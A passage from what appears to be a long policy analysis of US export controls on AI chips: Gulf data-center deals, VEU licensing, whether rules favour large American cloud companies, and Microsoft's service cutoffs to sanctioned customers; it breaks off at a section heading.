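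G42's 2025 license was too small even for the first stage of Stargate UAE. Just Security estimated that 35,000 GB300s would fill a 100-megawatt data center, so the 200-megawatt first stage would take about 70,000. The remaining chips would have to arrive under the July rule or come from another company's allowance.

War has since become as serious an obstacle as licensing. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the UAE now expects to spread most of the 5 gigawatts across the country instead of building one campus. Officials were considering adding air defenses and putting some facilities underground. G42 said work was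 progressing as planned.

Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security calculated that a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs and war insurance would probably push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. American companies with permission to send unlimited chips may therefore choose not to.

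Saudi Arabia is also continuing with its data center plans. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported that Humain wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors and planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. The planned capacity is 60 times what the chips licensed to Humain in 2025 would fill.

### Did the Gulf get its chips through American companies or by bargaining?

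There is good evidence that American companies became the channel for AI chips going to the UAE. The draft agreement gave them four-fifths of the country's chips. Microsoft had licenses two months before G42 got its large one, and the July list gives eight American companies permanent access, while G42's access expires. Microsoft's investment in G42 and its audit rights also made G42 a more acceptable customer in Washington. Microsoft's chips are the only installed ones with a published count.

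But G42's license of November 2025 was much larger than any published license for Microsoft in the UAE, and by July 2026 the Emirati government could buy chips without approval from anyone in the United States. These gains are hard to explain if American companies controlled the UAE's access to chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon had directly approached the White House after the war with Iran began. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return for the July rule, and no visible concession on China or Russia.

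Gulf money gives the host country another kind of influence. In November 2026, Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI had signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi and that funds in the region were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they invested, OpenAI would depend on the Gulf for capital as well as sites, while Washington pressed for American ownership of G42.

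The UAE won chips of its own by bargaining with Washington, but its access is less secure than that of the American companies. G42 has removed Chinese equipment, accepted audits and agreed to let American officials monitor its clusters. To keep buying chips, it may still have to sell control of itself to American owners, a condition that Microsoft, as an American company, does not face. If G42 does sell, the chips will be hosted by another American company, though one with large Emirati shareholders.

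Ownership of a chip also does not determine who uses it. G42 may own chips that run OpenAI's models, Humain may own chips that xAI rents, and Microsoft's chips serve Emirati ministries. The license figures do not show how much of the computing Emirati and Saudi users can use for their own purposes.

### What the Gulf cannot show about other countries

Few governments could offer what the UAE offered. The UAE says it is ahead of schedule on a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. It has cheap energy, hosts American troops and supported the United States during the war with Iran. BIS cited the military partnership and Emirati investment when it explained the July rule. A country with none of these advantages might get the same treatment from Washington if its security were good enough, but the Gulf agreements don't show whether it would.

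Wealth did not guarantee Saudi Arabia the same treatment as the UAE. It promised $600 billion and received the same license in November 2025, but it did not get the July upgrade. The difference might be due to the UAE's part in the war, its earlier defense agreement, G42's concessions on security, or personal ties to the president's circle. With only two countries to compare and at least four possible reasons, nobody can say which mattered.

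CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thought the two partnerships could serve as prototypes for other countries if the US government kept its leverage and supervised them well. Microsoft's part would be the easiest to copy because the host has to negotiate very little, but it requires an American company that wants to build there. Microsoft is spending $15.2 billion in the UAE, where, by Microsoft's count, 59 percent of people use generative AI, the highest share in the world. A poorer country may find that no company wants to apply for a license on its behalf, and it would have little to offer the US government in exchange for its own license.

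## Do these rules favor the largest American cloud companies over their rivals?

The AI Diffusion Rule would have favored American cloud companies that already had very large fleets of AI chips at home. The rule now in force favors American companies of any size over foreign ones, but only in five countries. Neither rule explains much of the lead that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have abroad. At the end of 2024, before either rule existed, the three companies ran about three quarters of the AI cloud hubs that Oxford researchers counted outside the United States and China. The 2023 headquarters test has probably affected competition most so far, because it keeps advanced chips from the Chinese companies that were their main rivals in other countries.

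### Who owns the AI chips outside the United States and China?

A chip can be in one country, owned by a company from a second and controlled by a party in a third. For example, a cluster in Malaysia can belong to an American company and run a Japanese customer's models. Most published figures measure location or ownership, and nobody has a good measure of control.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) asked how much AI computing each country has on its territory, which countries' companies own it, and which supply the chips. They studied nine large cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70 percent of the world market. They used the providers' customer websites to record which chips each one offered and where. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 cloud regions (clusters of large,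 interconnected data centers), of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Nine of those countries had only hardware suited to running finished models.

Satariano and Mozur (2025), in a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, gave the count by nationality of operator:

| Operator's home | AI hubs in total | AI hubs abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 63 |
| China | 39 | 19 |
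| Europe | 6 | Not given |

These numbers allow a rough answer for the rest of the world. The United States hosted 26 of the 132 hubs and China 22, which leaves 84 elsewhere. American companies ran 63 hubs abroad, and at most two of those can have been in China, because Chinese companies ran 20 of the 22 there. So American companies ran at least 61 of the 84:

61 ÷ 84 ≈ 73 percent

The count has two serious weaknesses. It gives a hub with a few hundred old chips the same weight as one with 100,000 new ones. It also leaves out Oracle, G42 and every local cloud company in countries such as India and Malaysia, so the true American share of hubs is probably lower. The researchers noted that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

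*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) weights data-center projects by investment to account for differences in size. It uses public information on 775 projects outside the United States, worth a total of $360 billion, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the total value. Among projects reported to involve AI, they operated 27 percent, which accounted for 56 percent of the value.

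Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the total value. Excluding that part raises the American share from 48 to 75 percent (48 ÷ 64). But many of the projects with no known operator were still plans, and local companies may end up running them. The dataset also includes projects in China, where public information is scarce. It counts some companies as operators by default, including Equinix, an American company that mostly rents out space to companies that bring their own machines, and as a landlord does not decide who uses the chips.

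The share in late 2026 is unknown. Both studies are at least two years out of date, and together they support a range of about half to three quarters.

#### Ownership worldwide

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, has more recent figures, but they cover the whole world. It estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of all AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It made this estimate by dividing chip vendors' sales among buyers. For Nvidia's chips, it relied on the company's disclosures that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-center revenue, and on analysts' estimates of how much each one bought.

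Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, so by its count OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing they use. Meta's chips count toward the 71 percent even though Meta has no cloud division. "Sovereign AI" projects, which foreign governments support, made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of these projects too.

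The ownership figures do not include location, so Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate it separately. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI computing sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. An earlier study of AI supercomputers alone, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found a similar split, with 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China.

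The 71 and 72 percent figures, even combined, don't establish that American companies own most of the computing in other countries. Both figures could in principle be right whether the five companies kept all their chips in the United States or owned every chip abroad.

#### Market shares

Cloud market shares are easier to find, but they measure sales of all rented computing, most of it unrelated to AI. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at roughly 70 percent, with Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent holding much of the rest. Amazon's cloud business is the largest. Parekh (2026), in *'The Gang's All Here' in AI*, reported that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46 billion, up 39 percent from a year earlier.

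Buyers other than the largest cloud companies still get a large share of Nvidia's chips. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, found that hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center sales in its latest quarter. The other $47.5 billion, or 44 percent, came from AI developers and "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Many of those buyers are also American.

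### The cost of getting approved

Nobody has published what it would cost an operator to meet the conditions for VEU status. Patel and colleagues counted 19 certification and policy requirements under the AI Diffusion Rule. Some costs, such as guards and monitoring equipment, grow with the size of the operator, but lawyers, a security plan and a reporting system cost about the same for 5,000 chips as for 500,000.

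Suppose these fixed costs come to $20 million, a figure invented for the example. CSIS valued 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each.

| Company's fleet, in H100s | Value of the chips | $20 million as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $125 million | 16 percent |
| 50,000 | $1.25 billion | 1.6 percent |
| 2 million | $50 billion | 0.04 percent |

The largest American cloud companies also have less to change to meet the rules. CSIS noted that many operators in unlisted countries had built their networks with cheap Chinese equipment, which they would have had to replace.

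Waiting for approval could cost a small operator more than applying for it. Developers usually borrow heavily to build data centers and count on customers arriving quickly. Interest on $1 billion borrowed at 9 percent is $7.5 million a month, even if the chips haven't arrived. A hyperscaler whose project in one country is late can put the chips somewhere else.

CSIS expected local operators to respond by leasing their buildings to American or allied companies that already had approval. A Malaysian developer would then stay in business as a landlord, while its tenant owned the chips and chose the customers. This can be a reasonable business. In Australia, which was a listed country, AirTrunk, NextDC and Canberra Data Centers have grown large mainly by building for hyperscalers, though they did so without pressure from an export rule.

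Patel and colleagues expected the rules to burden some smaller companies but not the largest neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius and G42, because these could keep building in listed countries and would get licenses elsewhere. G42's later experience suggests this was too optimistic for a foreign company. G42 had strict security but still had to wait while the US government approved American companies first.

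In the five countries singled out in November 2026, American companies no longer face most of these costs, because the exporter only has to file reports. A start-up from Texas can send 500 chips to Thailand on the same terms as Microsoft. For the UAE, however, the rules rely on a list of approved names, which favors companies that officials already know. BIS's list of July 2026 gives permanent access to eight American companies, all of them famous. CoreWeave, which Epoch AI describes as the largest neocloud, with 850 megawatts of active capacity, is not on the list and would have to apply or get a license.

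### Limits set as a share of the fleet

The AI Diffusion Rule's 7 percent limit on computing in any one unlisted country depended on how many chips a company had everywhere else. If a universal VEU has *R* chips in the rest of the world, the largest number *m* it can place in Malaysia is:

*m* = 0.07 × (*m* + *R*), so *m* = (0.07 ÷ 0.93) × *R* ≈ 0.075 × *R*

Cedar and Tern are two hypothetical American companies that both hold universal status and want to put 40,000 H100s in Malaysia. Cedar is an old cloud company with 2 million H100s in the United States. Tern is new and has only 20,000 there because it found cheaper power and land abroad.

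| | Cedar | Tern |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in the United States | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| H100s planned for Malaysia | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Malaysian share of the resulting fleet | 2 percent | 67 percent |
| Most it could place in Malaysia without growing elsewhere | about 150,500 | about 1,500 |

Cedar can put all 40,000 chips in Malaysia and still have room for another 110,000. Tern can place fewer than 1,700, the number almost any buyer could get each year under the small-order exception. To put all 40,000 in Malaysia, Tern would need about 531,000 chips elsewhere, 511,000 more than it has. At $25,000 per chip, it would have to spend $12.8 billion on chips for other data centers before it could put $1 billion worth in Malaysia.

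Cedar's limit also rises automatically as it builds in the United States. If it doubles its American fleet to serve American customers, it can double its presence in Malaysia without asking BIS for permission.

Tern could instead have applied for national VEU status in Malaysia, where the rising cap would have left room for its 40,000 chips. The percentage limit therefore slowed Tern's expansion without ruling it out.

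In practice, the limit did not neatly separate large companies from small ones. Oracle's and Microsoft's plans for Malaysia, for example, would have taken them up to the limit or past it. Size helped a company only if most of its chips were in other countries. The large American companies that depended least on any single unlisted country had the most to gain.

The limits probably had little effect on the market, since BIS never enforced them and has now rescinded them. Companies had about four months to change their plans, and those that doubted the new administration would keep the rule had reason to wait.

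### Rules about headquarters

#### Chinese cloud companies

Chinese companies ran at least 17 of the AI hubs outside the United States and China, while European companies ran no more than six. Satariano and Mozur reported that 16 of the 19 hubs Chinese companies had abroad used Nvidia chips, because the companies had been able to buy them before the restrictions. Under the headquarters test, BIS now refuses by default to let these companies buy new Nvidia chips anywhere in the world.

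Chinese cloud companies have no equally good replacement for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026. A Chinese cloud company in Singapore can keep renting out its old chips, but its American competitor can offer newer ones. BIS had a security reason for the restriction, and few people in Washington would see Alibaba's loss of business as a flaw. The restriction is still a large commercial benefit to the companies that compete with Alibaba, including European and local ones.

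#### European, Japanese and local companies

American companies gained a narrower advantage in November 2026. The American companies CoreWeave and Lambda can send chips to Singapore without a license if the exporter files reports, but Nebius, which is Dutch, and Nscale, which is British, need licenses. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, all four could have applied for the same universal status. Local companies in the five countries face the license requirement at home, where they do most of their business.

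How much this matters depends on how quickly BIS approves the applications. If it approves most of them within a month, Nebius loses a little time and pays some legal fees. If it takes six months, a customer in a hurry will go to CoreWeave. BIS has published no processing times for the new requirement, which is only weeks old.

#### Operators with Chinese customers

Without a license, a data center may now rent only about 200 GB300s to Chinese companies. This limit applies to every operator, but some depend on those customers much more than others. CSIS reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That would be enough for about 220,000 GB300s, based on Just Security's estimate that 35,000 of them use 100 megawatts.

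Some of ByteDance's capacity may use less advanced chips or run its video recommendations, which are exempt. Even so, a Malaysian operator that built for one large Chinese tenant could lose most of its income, while a hyperscaler with thousands of customers could fill the space. An American operator with the same tenant would have the same problem, so the disadvantage here comes from the operator's customers, not its nationality.

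### The regulatory-capture argument

In January 2025, Patel and colleagues accused Microsoft, Amazon and Google of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. They argued that the hyperscalers would easily qualify for universal status, while operators without approval would have to share a small country allocation that one medium-sized cluster could use up. Cloud companies would also have to monitor their largest customers' activity, so a smaller competitor could no longer win business by promising complete confidentiality. In their view, the chips that local operators could not buy would go to hyperscalers instead, and Nvidia's total sales might hardly change.

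Most of this is convincing about who would gain, but it does not establish that the companies asked for the rule or shaped it. The 7 percent limit is hard to explain as a favor to Microsoft, whose plans came up against it, and no company seeking an advantage would have asked BIS to limit how much it could build outside the United States.

The companies' public positions do not fit a simple story of capture either.

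**Oracle** began fighting the rule before it appeared. CSIS counted three increasingly angry blog posts by Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, between December 2024 and February 2025. Glueck argued that BIS would shrink the world market for American companies and hand much of it to Chinese ones. Oracle's plans for Malaysia were also at stake.

On the day the Biden administration announced the rule, Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, accused it of trying to rig the market and stifle competition. Nvidia makes more money if it can sell to everyone, and it has a particular reason to want customers besides the hyperscalers. Tunguz points out that the hyperscalers are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's, while the neoclouds are not. A rule that pushed foreign demand toward Amazon and Google would have made Nvidia more dependent on its future competitors.

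Microsoft first said it was confident of meeting the rule's security standards. In late February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to change the rule. He wanted to keep the security standards but objected to the numerical limits and to putting friendly countries such as Poland, India and Switzerland in a second tier. He warned that customers in those countries would turn to China.

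Microsoft's opposition is the best single argument against the charge of regulatory capture, but an incomplete one. Microsoft wanted to drop the part of the rule that restricted it and keep the part that it could meet more cheaply than a small competitor could. The effect on smaller rivals would be much the same whether the company took that position because it sincerely believes in secure data centers, because it would profit, or both.

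**Amazon** said less in public about the AI Diffusion Rule. Its best-documented position concerns a bill that would have changed who gets chips first.

### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, was a 2025 proposal to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Before selling these chips to China or another country of concern, a chipmaker would have had to offer them to American customers and certify that it had no backlog of American orders. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, led the effort.

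The bill also contained an exception for "trusted" US companies. A company that met conditions on security, ownership and audits could have sent chips to its own data centers abroad without a separate license each time. This resembled universal VEU status but was open only to US companies, so a Japanese or French cloud company would have had no equivalent.

Microsoft supported the bill openly. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff it supported the bill, and that the AI developer Anthropic supported it too. All three buy or rent enormous numbers of chips, so they would have gained from less Chinese competition for the supply. Microsoft and Amazon would also have benefited from the exception, since both were trying to build in countries where they needed licenses.

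Nvidia opposed the bill. The company denied that its foreign sales kept American customers waiting, and argued that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the bill worse for the United States than the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December. Parts of the idea later became regulation. In January 2026, BIS began requiring companies that wanted to sell H200s to China to certify that American customers would face no delay. The November exclusion gives every American company in five countries something close to what the GAIN AI Act offered only to trusted companies, and BIS's summary mentions no audit.

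This episode is stronger evidence of large cloud companies seeking favorable export rules than anything known about the AI Diffusion Rule. It also shows the limits of their influence, because two of the three largest lost to Nvidia. The priority for American buyers would not have favored large companies over small ones, since a university ordering 500 chips would have had the same right as Microsoft to buy before a Chinese customer.

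### Would the largest companies lead anyway?

The American cloud companies were far ahead abroad before BIS wrote rules for foreign data centers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of the data centers of six large American and Chinese cloud companies as of October 2023, the month BIS released the headquarters test. They then used statistical models to find what predicted whether a country hosted American or Chinese data centers. Countries that imported more from the United States hosted more American cloud infrastructure, and those that imported more from China hosted more Chinese infrastructure. Countries with a history of conflict with either power were much less likely to host its companies, and lost trade explained only part of the difference.

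They concluded that trade and the host governments' own choices mattered more than pressure from Washington or Beijing. Their evidence consists of correlations from a single point in time and covers all kinds of cloud computing. Still, the pattern predates the rules, so the rules are unlikely to have caused it.

The five largest companies' share of the world's AI chips recently grew from 63 to 71 percent in less than two years. This probably reflects how much they spent in the United States, which is a simpler explanation than export controls. Most AI computing is in the United States, and companies need no export license to install it there.

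A lack of capital and reliable electricity holds back some small African operators that chip controls barely affect. Exempting them from every US rule would not solve either problem. Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, spent three years planning one of the continent's most advanced data centers. It needed only hundreds of Nvidia chips, well below the small-order limit in the AI Diffusion Rule. Satariano and Mozur reported that Cassava's five data centers would together cost $500 million and meet 10 to 20 percent of the region's demand. Brad Smith cited unreliable electricity as another obstacle in much of Africa.

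#### Are large operators easier to inspect?

BIS can also defend favoring large companies on security grounds. A few hyperscalers with compliance departments are easier to supervise than hundreds of new operators, some of which may exist only on paper. Smuggling is a real risk. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI found this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

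Those figures support closer checks in Malaysia, but they are not broken down by type of buyer, so they cannot show that hyperscalers are safer than an honest, mid-sized local operator. Physical security also does not determine who uses the chips. Patel and colleagues noted that ByteDance was getting large amounts of computing from American clouds, which was legal at the time.

The inspection argument also justifies rules about size or conduct better than rules about nationality. A small American start-up is no easier to inspect in Thailand than Nebius is, yet under the November rule only Nebius needs a license. BIS could answer that it can investigate and punish a company more easily if its executives and assets are in the United States. That is reasonable, but it would apply less to companies from the Netherlands or Japan, whose governments cooperate with Washington on export control, than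 to companies from countries that do not.

### How to separate the rules from scale

The November rule makes it possible to test these explanations because it treats similar companies differently. CoreWeave and Nebius are in the same business, but only CoreWeave has an American headquarters. If CoreWeave expands in Singapore and Nebius stops expanding there, while both keep growing in countries where neither needs a license, the headquarters requirement is the likely cause. CoreWeave and Microsoft have the same legal position in Singapore, so a widening gap between them there would point to money, customers or some other advantage of scale.

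Researchers could also compare countries. Suppose the American share of new AI chips rises from 60 to 75 percent in Malaysia over two years, and by 10 points in a similar country with no license requirement. The rule could then explain only about 5 of Malaysia's 15 points, and other causes might account for some of those. BIS chose Malaysia because of smuggling, and on the same day it limited Chinese companies' ability to rent chips. A local operator might therefore shrink because it lost ByteDance as a customer, not because it needed a license for its chips.

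License records would help to settle this if they showed how long BIS took with each application, what conditions it set and how often it refused, broken down by the applicant's size and home country. Long waits for both Malaysian and Dutch companies would suggest that nationality is the obstacle. If the Dutch company Nebius got its licenses quickly and a small Malaysian company did not, differences in compliance experience or doubts about the smaller company's customers would be more likely explanations.

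The public data are not yet enough to make any of these comparisons. Epoch AI can estimate who owns the world's chips and which countries they went to, but its ownership figures do not show where each company's chips are. BIS will soon know both who owns the chips and where they are for the five countries, from the monthly reports on shipments to American companies and the license applications for everyone else.

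## Who decides what computing another country gets, Washington or the cloud company?

Both decide, at different levels. Washington determines which companies can bring advanced chips into a restricted country, and it can stop the supply at any time. The cloud company that owns the chips determines which of the country's users get computing, how much and at what price. Either can refuse, and export law doesn't let one force the other to agree, since a license permits a sale but doesn't require it. Washington's refusal is much stronger because it binds every cloud company, whereas a customer turned away by one company can try another.

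### Five powers

A licensing decision combines at least five powers, and the government and the operator share each of them differently.

| Power | What the US government decides | What the operator must do | What the operator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting eligibility | Which countries and companies can receive chips | Show who owns it, and find out who owns its customers | Whether to build in a country, and which lawful customers to accept |
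| Dividing a limited quantity | Any cap on a country, company or group of customers | Stay under the caps | How to share its chips among countries, customers and its own products |
| Setting terms of use | Security conditions and forbidden uses | Apply them to its staff and customers | Prices, contract terms and any bans of its own |
| Monitoring | What it wants reported, and when to inspect | Keep records and report | What else to record about its customers |
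| Withdrawing access | Whether to revoke an approval or put a customer under sanctions | Stop when the law requires it | Whether to drop a customer for its own reasons |

#### Setting eligibility

Washington almost completely controls which companies qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) named eight American companies in its rule for the UAE, and its November rule lets any company headquartered in the United States qualify in five other countries.

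Control over customers is more divided. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security told data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in a D:5 country or Macau. The limit on renting, however, depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A start-up in Singapore with a Chinese investor holding 15 percent would normally be outside the limit, but the operator still has to look into that investor. If the answers are unclear, the operator loses little by refusing a customer that wants 100 chips, but it might lose its supply of new chips if it accepts the customer by mistake. Operators will probably turn away some lawful customers for this reason, without any official having decided that they should.

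#### Dividing a limited quantity

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the government would have divided the supply itself, but BIS has dropped the country quotas. Two remaining caps concern China: the November limit on renting to Chinese companies, and the cap on H200 sales to China that BIS set in the Federal Register (2026). For other countries, BIS can still limit quantities through individual licenses, but no published rule sets how much computing Malaysia or Brazil can have.

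The cloud companies' choices therefore matter more than they would have under the quotas. Suppose an American company has 10,000 H100s in Kuala Lumpur and receives these requests:

- a hospital network wants 2,000
- a bank wants 3,000
- a government project to train a Malay-language model wants 4,000
- the company's own product team wants 6,000.

The requests total 15,000 chips, at least 5,000 more than the company can supply. None of the customers is Chinese, and US export rules don't specify whom the company should serve. The company can fill the product team's request first and offer the remaining 4,000 chips to the highest bidder. If the language project gets nothing, its managers cannot appeal to BIS, which never considered how to divide the chips.

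This is the strongest support for calling the company a licensor. But a company that sells to whoever pays its published price acts like any other seller of something scarce. It comes closer to licensing when it picks customers for reasons other than price, or when its customers can't buy computing elsewhere. Nvidia makes a similar choice earlier in the supply chain, when it decides whose orders to fill first.

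#### Setting terms of use

The 2024 VEU rule bound operators to the conditions in their approval letters and forbade any use for the activities in part 744 of the EAR, such as weapons programs. Under the version in the Federal Register, the conditions on an item stop applying once it no longer needs a license for that country, though the operator can still be punished for earlier violations. If Washington lifts a license requirement for diplomatic reasons, it also gives up its conditions on those chips.

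A company's own terms have no such link to export law. The company can forbid gambling, facial recognition or anything else it doesn't want to host, and change the list when a contract comes up for renewal. In the five countries that BIS singled out in November, an American operator receives its chips without a license and so without license conditions. Apart from the limit on Chinese customers and the general prohibitions in the EAR, the only terms a Malaysian user faces there are the company's.

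#### Monitoring

The operator sees far more than it has to report. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what computing providers can learn about customers without reading their code or data. Providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues thought a provider could probably use these to work out how much computing a job had consumed and whether it was large-scale training or running a finished model. The provider could not tell what data went into a model or whether the developer had carried out a particular safety test.

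This matters for the November exemption for recommendation systems. A provider could probably tell that a Chinese customer had begun a very large training run. It would have more trouble confirming that the model was a recommendation system, because that depends on details providers normally cannot see. Heim and colleagues also listed evasion as an unsolved problem, since a customer might disguise one kind of job as another.

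US export law does not entitle host governments to the reports that go to Washington, so they have to get the information from the operator under their own law.

#### Withdrawing access

BIS can revoke VEU status and quickly rewrite the rules. According to the Federal Register notice of the 2024 program, the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, exempts such rules from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. The act also exempts BIS's decisions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies, which leaves a foreign operator few grounds to sue.

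Revoking an authorization works slowly, however, because the operator keeps the chips it already has. A cloud company can end a customer's access to any of its chips in minutes. So the fastest way for Washington to deprive someone abroad of computing is to order an American cloud company to cut off their access.

### Two accounts of the same arrangement

#### The company as regulatory intermediary

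Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use cloud companies to apply rules about AI. Providers would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify who their customers are and what they are doing, and in some cases enforce the rules by restricting access.

Governments already rely on companies in other industries to enforce rules. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding when the rules require it, and banks keep records and look for money laundering. Companies do this work because they deal with the public directly, and officials could never inspect every passenger or payment. The same reasoning applies to AI, whose largest training runs take place in a few very large data centers.

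The scheme's main American example was a 2023 executive order that told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those training very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule brought back part of the idea through a license requirement for chips that makes the operator investigate its customers.

In this account, the government keeps the power to set eligibility and quantities, while the company does most of the monitoring and cutting off of customers. The company's judgment matters only where the rules are vague. This fairly describes a cloud company refusing a large Chinese customer, but not one choosing between a hospital and a bank in Kuala Lumpur, because no regulator has asked the company to make that choice on its behalf.

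The comparison with banks is also weaker abroad. Banks in most countries check their customers under national laws based on international standards, whereas a Malaysian company that rents computing from an American one faces checks designed only in Washington. Heim and colleagues thought many countries would need to adopt the scheme, both to stop AI work from moving to places with weaker oversight and to address other governments' concerns. They warned that oversight could otherwise affect American providers' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies. The United States has so far built its version without an international agreement.

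#### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) described how many global networks grow unevenly, so that a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. They argued that a state can exploit a hub if it has effective legal authority over the hub and suitable institutions and norms at home.

A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, known as the "panopticon" effect, or shut others out of it, known as the "chokepoint" effect (The Wilson Quarterly, 2020). A well-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The United States obtained data from SWIFT to trace terrorist financing and later pressed for Iranian banks to be excluded.

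Advanced computing fits the theory well. The American companies that design the chips and own most of the large clouds are subject to US law, and BIS has the staff, legal authority and decades of experience. Reports on customers serve as the theory's panopticon, and the headquarters test serves as its chokepoint. Washington has two hubs to use, one after the other. It can stop a chip from reaching a country, or let the chip go to an American company's data center there and control who uses it.

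The theory is mostly about states, but a company might also be able to exploit a hub. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defined weaponized interdependence as a condition in which "an actor" can use its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others, which doesn't exclude a company such as Microsoft. A cloud company that threatened to leave a country unless it got cheap land or a tax exemption would be using its position in much the same way as a government would.

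In both accounts, the state is usually in charge. The accounts would be incomplete if companies regularly cut off foreign customers for their own reasons, so it helps to check who ordered the cutoff in actual cases.

### Three customers who lost services

The best-documented cases all involve Microsoft and happened in 2025. They concern email, storage and other cloud services, and none of the customers lost VEU status or a chip license. The cases are still relevant because the same companies could cut off rented AI computing in the same way, under the same kinds of authority. The main question in each case is whether Microsoft could lawfully have continued service.

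#### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions by executive order on the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defense minister. The US government then put the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list. The order, based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, forbids Americans to provide a listed person with funds, goods or services.

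In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official but said it had never stopped serving the court itself and had been in contact with it throughout. Microsoft's statement does not make clear whether the company or the ICC closed the account.

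Microsoft was under no published order to close it. The sanctions applied to every American company, and each had to work out what they required. But Microsoft had very little choice about Khan, since knowingly providing a service to him without permission could have been a crime. It had some choice about the court, which it continued to serve.

Khan could ask the Treasury Department to remove him from the list or to license the service. Suing Microsoft would have been much less promising, because the company could argue that US law prohibited it from performing the contract. The court as a whole could more practically change suppliers, and Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

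#### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49 percent of it. On July 18, 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara, which barred EU companies from making economic resources available to it. A few days later, Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email and Teams accounts.

The pressure on Microsoft came from the European Union. Neither the United States nor India had sanctioned Nayara. The company complained that Microsoft had given no notice before suspending services Nayara had already paid for, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. EU law does bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries, so Microsoft had a real legal problem, but it is less clear that it had to cut off an Indian customer in India to solve it.

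Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore its services. Microsoft did so on July 30, before the court ruled, and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. The sanctions were still in force, so either Microsoft had been too cautious at first or it had found a lawful way to continue that it could have looked for earlier.

Companies often behave like this when rules are uncertain and penalties are high. Their lawyers read a rule broadly, and the company refuses a customer even though no government specifically ordered it to. The November limit on renting to Chinese companies could easily have the same effect, because it leaves several questions open, such as whether unrelated customers count together.

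Nayara got its services back in just over a week. It had a national court willing to hear the case, and Microsoft has a large business in India to protect. A refinery in a country with slower courts and a smaller market might have waited much longer.

#### The Israeli military unit

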